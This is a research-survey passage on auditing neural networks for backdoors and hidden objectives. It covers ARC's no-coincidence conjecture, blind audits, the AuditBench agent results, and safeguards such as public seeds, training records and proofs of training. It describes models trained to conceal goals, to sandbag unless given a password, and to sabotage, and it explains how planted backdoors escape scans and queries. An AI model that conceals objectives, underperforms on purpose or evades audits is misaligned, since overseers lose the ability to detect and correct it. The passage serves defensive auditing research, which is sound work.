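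The estimate for reversible circuits also assumes that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations, which is a conjecture, as *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) notes. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) proves a weaker statement, that with roughly nk·log(1/ε) random gates, the outputs for any k inputs are within ε of those of a random permutation. For k = 2 and a small enough ε, a standard variance argument then implies that at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ has the property. This bound is far weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it does establish that the property is rare.

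### Why a certificate is weaker than a proof

V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of failing the test, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. If it can't distinguish these from the rest, it will also accept the other 63%.

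If V had to be right about every circuit, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short, checkable proof, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. A single input is enough to prove that a circuit lacks the property P, but there is no obvious short proof that no such input exists.

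Neyman and colleagues show that deciding whether a circuit has the property P is coNP-hard, using a circuit that may contain a secret trigger. Let T be a program that outputs 1 only on the trigger, if it has one. The reversible circuit reads three n-bit strings x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless T(x) = 1. If no trigger exists, the circuit always flips z, so it has P. If a trigger exists, the circuit leaves z unchanged when x is the trigger, so it lacks P. Their footnote states the last step of this proof the wrong way round.

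If a verifier classified every circuit of this form correctly, NP would therefore equal coNP. The conjecture doesn't require such a verifier. Circuits that flip or preserve a whole block of bits are extremely rare among random circuits, so V could accept all of them, with or without a trigger. Even if the conjecture is true, then, it does not guarantee a short certificate that a network has no backdoor.

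### What it would mean for detecting structure

If the conjecture is true, anyone with the right advice could distinguish any circuit that has the property from random ones with an advantage of at least 0.99. If it is false, every efficient verifier either misses some circuits with the property or accepts too many random ones. Some improbable behaviour would then have no explanation that an efficient program could check, however long someone had searched for one. Neyman and colleagues say this might cause them to lose faith that neural networks are explainable, but it would not show that ordinary training produces networks with such behaviour.

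The conjecture doesn't provide a way to find the advice, which can be much harder than checking it. With a planted clique, for example, anyone can quickly check a list of 50 members by looking at its 1,225 pairs, but finding a large clique may be infeasible. Trying every string is impractical even for short advice, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits. The person who planted the structure may have the certificate, but has no reason to share it.

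A certificate also wouldn't show where the structure came from. For example, V could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates. An auditor would still have to decide whether training explains the structure, as with outliers in the spectral test.

Not every planted secret creates an improbable property. For example, the conjecture does not apply to the statistically undetectable backdoor, because clean matrices also have near-cancelling vectors.

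Certificates are most useful for claims about rare inputs, because sampling can't confirm that a network never does something on any of 2²ⁿ inputs. They are less necessary for ARC's motivating example, that a trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network does. A tester can confirm this by running the network on a sample, as the verifier in ARC's first attempt could.

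### The case for the conjecture

The main argument is the intuition Gowers describes. ARC has also tested it on small reversible circuits. Neyman reports that when he and his colleagues generated circuits with the property, they could immediately see the structure responsible. He gives no sizes or counts, and he acknowledges that larger circuits may differ.

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher describes a version that ARC has proved for a simpler setting. The setting is a random graph on three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A typical graph has about n^1.5 triangles. A graph with more than about n^1.75, by a margin that grows with n, has more triangles than chance should produce in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. Given short advice, a verifier can confirm that such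 a graph is unusual, in time proportional to the number of edges. The time limit matters because a slower program could count the triangles directly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons, but ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting.

### Objections and attempted counterexamples

ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Some see it as too close to NP = coNP. The researchers reply that random objects almost always look random, so V only has to detect any structure that might produce the property, which is much easier than deciding whether that structure produces it.

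Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how much the choice of 99% matters. De Bona runs the verifier a second time on a transformed circuit. The transformed circuit has the property if the original did and lacks it if the original was a false alarm, so the second run can catch some of the false alarms. Under an extra assumption about such transformations, repeating this brings the share of false alarms as close to zero as desired.

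Repeating the procedure quickly raises the limit on V's running time. If each round removed a tenth of the false alarms, reducing them from 1% to 0.01% would take 44 rounds. If each round also squared the time limit, its exponent would double 44 times. The procedure shows that the conjecture implies more than it first appears to, but this growth keeps it from proving NP = coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

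Another objection is that some short mathematical statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that the behaviour of many programs has no explanation simpler than running them. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) similarly contrasts Gowers's account of how mathematicians work with theorems about the difficulty of finding proofs. ARC replies that advice doesn't have to be a proof, and that an arbitrary program's behaviour is usually not surprising. If many programs were candidates, there is no need to explain why a particular one stops after exactly 100 steps. This reply addresses the examples, but it doesn't show that every outrageous coincidence has a reason.

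David Matolcsi, formerly of ARC, discusses a harder case, Hadamard matrices, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by 4, but Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple argument for why. A rough count that treats pairs of rows as independent predicts about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ such matrices of size 100, yet an algebraic construction produces one. If Hadamard matrices exist at every size divisible by 4 without a common reason, that would count against Gowers's principle. The circuit conjecture could still be true, since it covers only one property of circuits.

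The precise version has been hard to refute because it requires extreme improbability. In *refuting NCP*, awestover considered random logical formulas that usually have a solution. When random formulas have none, the known types of proof usually need exponential length. But a formula can lack a solution because, for example, a few clauses happen to contradict one another, which isn't an outrageous coincidence. The notes now include a label stating that such examples "don't count".

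Disproving the conjecture outright would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. If NP equalled coNP, some verifier would accept exactly the circuits that have the property, and so few random circuits have it that the conjecture would be true. A proof may be no more likely, since Neyman and colleagues suspect that the conjecture, if true, does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A disproof that assumes standard cryptographic conjectures seems more realistic.

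### From the conjecture to networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, but its current research applies the same idea to networks. ARC builds estimators that predict a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on samples. For random networks of a simple design, one estimator is more efficient than sampling, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. If a trained network's behaviour lies many standard deviations from such an estimate, the no-coincidence principle implies that there is structure to find. Giving the estimator advice that describes this structure should then correct the estimate.

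In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's essay, an ARC researcher hoped that the advice explaining a network would be about as large as the network itself, so a network with a trillion weights would need roughly a trillion numbers of advice. People could not read that much, but ARC intends it for programs.

There is still no method for finding this advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". Because an obfuscated network could defeat any efficient analysis of its finished weights, ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. A buyer who receives only the finished network would need the developer to have recorded that structure during training.

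## What audits have found and what a clean result establishes

Each test described so far detects one kind of trace, but an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. The best evidence on how well auditors cope comes from blind audits, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others search for it without knowing what it is.

### Blind audits by people

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known blind audit. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Szablewski and colleagues add that the teams did so by inspecting features from sparse autoencoders. Other techniques in the audit included making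 the model write the user's next message and letting it continue a text outside the chat format. Either may reveal what the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Unlike that audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models built to mislead the auditors, and the auditors lost. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which worked like a trigger for normal behaviour. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

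After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones. The sandbagging models were hard to recognise from their answers because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. The probes correctly flagged one of them, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes.

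The auditors then had another 80 hours, during which they could train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. It was therefore more useful for restoring performance without first detecting sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say that one team auditing ten models, five of them from a practice game, is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

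An audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested the models with about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and judged all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. The task was also easier, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

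The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but this didn't show in the averages because the benign versions sometimes misbehaved as well. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have revealed all three if the benign versions had behaved as well as the public Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign versions scored clearly worse than the public model, so an auditor who used the public model as the baseline might have flagged all five versions.

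### Audits by AI agents

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human auditors can't do. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had an agent replay the 2025 audit. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Access to the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were key to success, but an outside buyer usually wouldn't have the search tool. The researchers had also used this audit while developing the agent, so its success rate on a new case may be lower.

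AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four models. They trained two of the four on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained one model in each pair not to confess by showing it only good answers, and the other with a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

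An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It named ten possible behaviours at the end of each attempt, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, with prompts the agent writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
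| Text completion, with many prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with many prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means fixing the first words of the model's reply. Prefilling, text completion and having the model write user messages all work without access to the weights or activations, but they helped only when a second model supplied varied prompts. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write user messages, the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models repeating what they saw in training.

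White-box tools helped with some models. One model had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But on models with the stronger secrecy training, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by almost four percentage points. Some tools misled the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

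The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger secrecy training. When the agent used text completion with many prompts, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate with that tool was 58.0%, so its average on the other two groups must have been about 31%. The success rate for the whole benchmark is therefore a poor guide to any particular model.

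Some audits may fail because the model rarely shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the untouched Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the untouched model's. Only seven passed. If a model rarely shows a behaviour, a tool's failure to find it is weak evidence against the tool.

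### False alarms in audits

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent must name ten candidates whatever it finds. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent identifies a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a clean model.

Other experiments show that clean models can cause false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that a model with no planted behaviour often makes up a goal, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, when an auditor presses it to name one. They asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B model such questions and had a judge compare its answers with the AuditBench behaviours. The judge counted 9% of the answers as admitting a wish to make users emotionally attached, and 6.5% as admitting self-promotion.

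Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model produced false confessions on 4 of 22 audit questions, including that it had a hidden objective. Auditors therefore need to ask clean models the same questions.

### From known behaviours to unknown ones

An auditor who finds most behaviours of one kind has measured how well the audit detects that kind. This guarantees little about how well it detects kinds that leave different traces, and the same is true of trained detectors.

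In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 models with known planted behaviours to train one small add-on that makes such models describe their own behaviour. None of the 600 was built like the AuditBench models, yet an agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of attempts on that benchmark. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

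The add-on did less well on behaviours that differed more from its training examples. On a replica of the model from the 2025 audit, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. On the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' audit, it reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but also in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't sandbag. The add-on did not describe what the two sandbagging models actually did.

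Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviours that the base model already had when the add-on was trained. The model described these in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the same behaviours later. A method that works on recent changes may therefore be weaker on behaviours from a model's original training.

Artificial test models can be too easy to audit (see the section on activations), but they can also be too hard. *How to train your model organism* examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates activations into tokens. The planted behaviour was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Training that damages a model can therefore make its planted behaviour harder to detect with this tool. Szablewski and colleagues found that the best results generally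 required a reference model for comparison, which many leading models lack.

Researchers planted all these behaviours deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally. Failures probably generalise better than successes. If an audit misses behaviours that nobody tried to hide, there is little reason to expect it to find well-hidden ones.

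### What passing many queries establishes

The simplest audit sends a model many queries and checks the answers. Suppose the model fails on a share p of the queries from some distribution. The probability that it passes n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this probability less than 5%. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

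With 3,000 queries and no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. On a service with a million similar queries a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

The bound holds only if the queries are independent and the check is reliable. Anthropic's audit had 2,100 conversations from 700 starting instructions. If conversations with the same starting instruction always went the same way, the effective sample would be 700 and the bound would rise from 0.14% to 0.43%. If the checker detected only 60% of failures, the bound for 3,000 queries would be about 0.17%.

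The bound also applies only to the distribution that the queries came from. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one of every trillion ordinary queries. The chance that 3,000 queries include it is about three in a billion. The bound is still correct, because the model fails on only one in a trillion ordinary queries, but whoever planted the backdoor can make it fail every time by including the phrase. Choosing queries more cleverly helps find some backdoors, but others provably escape every efficient set of queries.

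### What a clean scan establishes

A scan of the weights or activations can find some triggers that no test query contains. How much a clean result should reassure a buyer depends mainly on how likely the scan is to detect planted structure when it is present. If one model in 1,000 has planted structure, and a scan detects it 90% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, a model that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of containing planted structure.

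This assumes that the scan has 90% power for everything somebody might plant. If half of planted structures are instead of kinds that the scan flags only as often as it flags clean models, the chance that a model contains one after a clean scan is about 1 in 1,800, only a little better than before the scan. An auditor can measure the power for known kinds by planting examples, but nobody can measure what share of real planted structures belongs to those kinds.

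An auditor should therefore state what the scan could have found. A defensible statement, with invented numbers, might read as follows.

> The auditor had all the weights of model M and of its declared base model, but no training data. The scan looked for backdoors in which a fixed phrase of up to ten tokens produces a fixed reply. To estimate the false-positive rate, the auditor fine-tuned 300 clean copies of the base model on ordinary chat data. The scan flagged three (1%, 95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%). To estimate power, the auditor planted such backdoors in another 200 copies, using four training methods. The scan flagged 180 (90%, 95% interval 85% to 94%), but only 37 of the 50 made with the hardest method. The scan did not flag model M. This result does not cover other kinds of trigger or behaviour.

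The result for the hardest method matters because an attacker can choose that method. The null is questionable if the supplier fine-tuned model M very differently from the 300 clean copies.

In general, a clean scan of a finished network can't establish that the model has no backdoor, because proofs show that some planted structure escapes every efficient test and some escapes almost every test of any kind. A scan also covers only the configuration scanned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that later adaptation can activate a backdoor that was dormant during the scan, and CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware.

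### Public random seeds

Because no single safeguard is enough, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several, including careful data sourcing and checks on where a model came from. Some of the impossibility results do not apply to evidence about a model's history, because they concern what a tester can learn from the finished network.

The backdoors and near-cancelling vectors hidden in a random first layer all require the supplier to choose the random numbers dishonestly. If the numbers come from a public seed, the auditor can recompute the layer and check that it matches, instead of having to tell two nearly identical distributions apart. The computational and statistical results for such layers don't apply to this check.

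A supplier and a customer can also create the seed together. The supplier chooses a secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. The customer then announces a second number, the supplier reveals the first, and they combine the two numbers. Neither can control the result if the other chose at random.

The supplier has to fix the training program before learning the seed. Otherwise, it could try a million variations of the program and keep one whose starting weights have a property found in only one network in a million. Using a public seed takes almost no computation, but the parties have to agree on it before training starts. It also doesn't prevent poisoned data or changes made after training. If training alters the first layer, an auditor can no longer tell from the finished weights whether that layer started from the agreed numbers.

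### Records of training

A training record fills that gap. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used to train from each saved copy to the next. The auditor reruns some of the intervals and checks that each leads to the next saved copy.

An auditor can use training records to detect hidden changes in the cases covered by the proof that queries can't rule out a backdoor, and by the results on obfuscated networks and on spikes added after training. In all three cases, the supplier changes an existing network, and rerunning the declared training would not reproduce the change.

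However, the auditor has to rerun a falsified interval to detect the falsification. If a record has 1,000 intervals and the supplier falsified 100 of them, rerunning 29 at random will catch at least one with about 95% probability. If the supplier falsified only one, the same check will catch it 2.9% of the time, and the auditor would need to rerun 950 intervals to reach 95%. Checking for a single late change therefore takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole training run.

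Saved copies of the model also take up a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and roughly a terabyte with the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs to resume. A thousand such copies would fill about a petabyte. The supplier must also let the auditor see the data and methods, which may be trade secrets. Different chips round numbers differently, so a rerun may not match exactly, and the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

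### Proofs that a training run was followed

Cryptographic proofs could let a customer verify a training run without rerunning it. The supplier publishes hashes of the data, the program and the seed, then produces a proof that running the program with that data and seed gives the delivered weights. The customer can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge version keeps the data secret.

Such a proof circumvents the same results that a training record does, but it covers every step, so a single falsified step would invalidate it. It relies on cryptographic assumptions, as do most of the backdoors it guards against. The main drawback is that, with known methods, proving a training step takes far more computation than carrying it out, which makes such proofs impractical for large language models. Secure chips that certify which program they ran are an alternative that requires less computation,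 but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Control of the training data

A record or proof of training does not show that the data were harmless. A supplier can prove every training step and still deliver a model with a backdoor if some of the training examples were poisoned.

A customer who controls the data can prevent this and can also sample from the null distribution by repeating the training, which isn't possible with the finished weights alone. Eggen and colleagues' conjecture about undetectable spikes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the customer can't repeat the training. Sampling this way requires at least one more training run, and usually many more.

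Inspecting the data also takes a lot of work. If a reviewer reads 3,000 documents chosen at random from a billion and finds nothing wrong, the bound of 0.1% still allows about a million poisoned ones. Reading a poisoned document may not reveal the problem, as with the lists of numbers from which a model learned to prefer cats. Tests such as activation clustering can search the whole collection, but they have the limits described earlier.

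Most customers start from a base model that someone else trained. Even if they prove every step of the fine-tuning and check every document used in it, they have no evidence about what the base model already contained.
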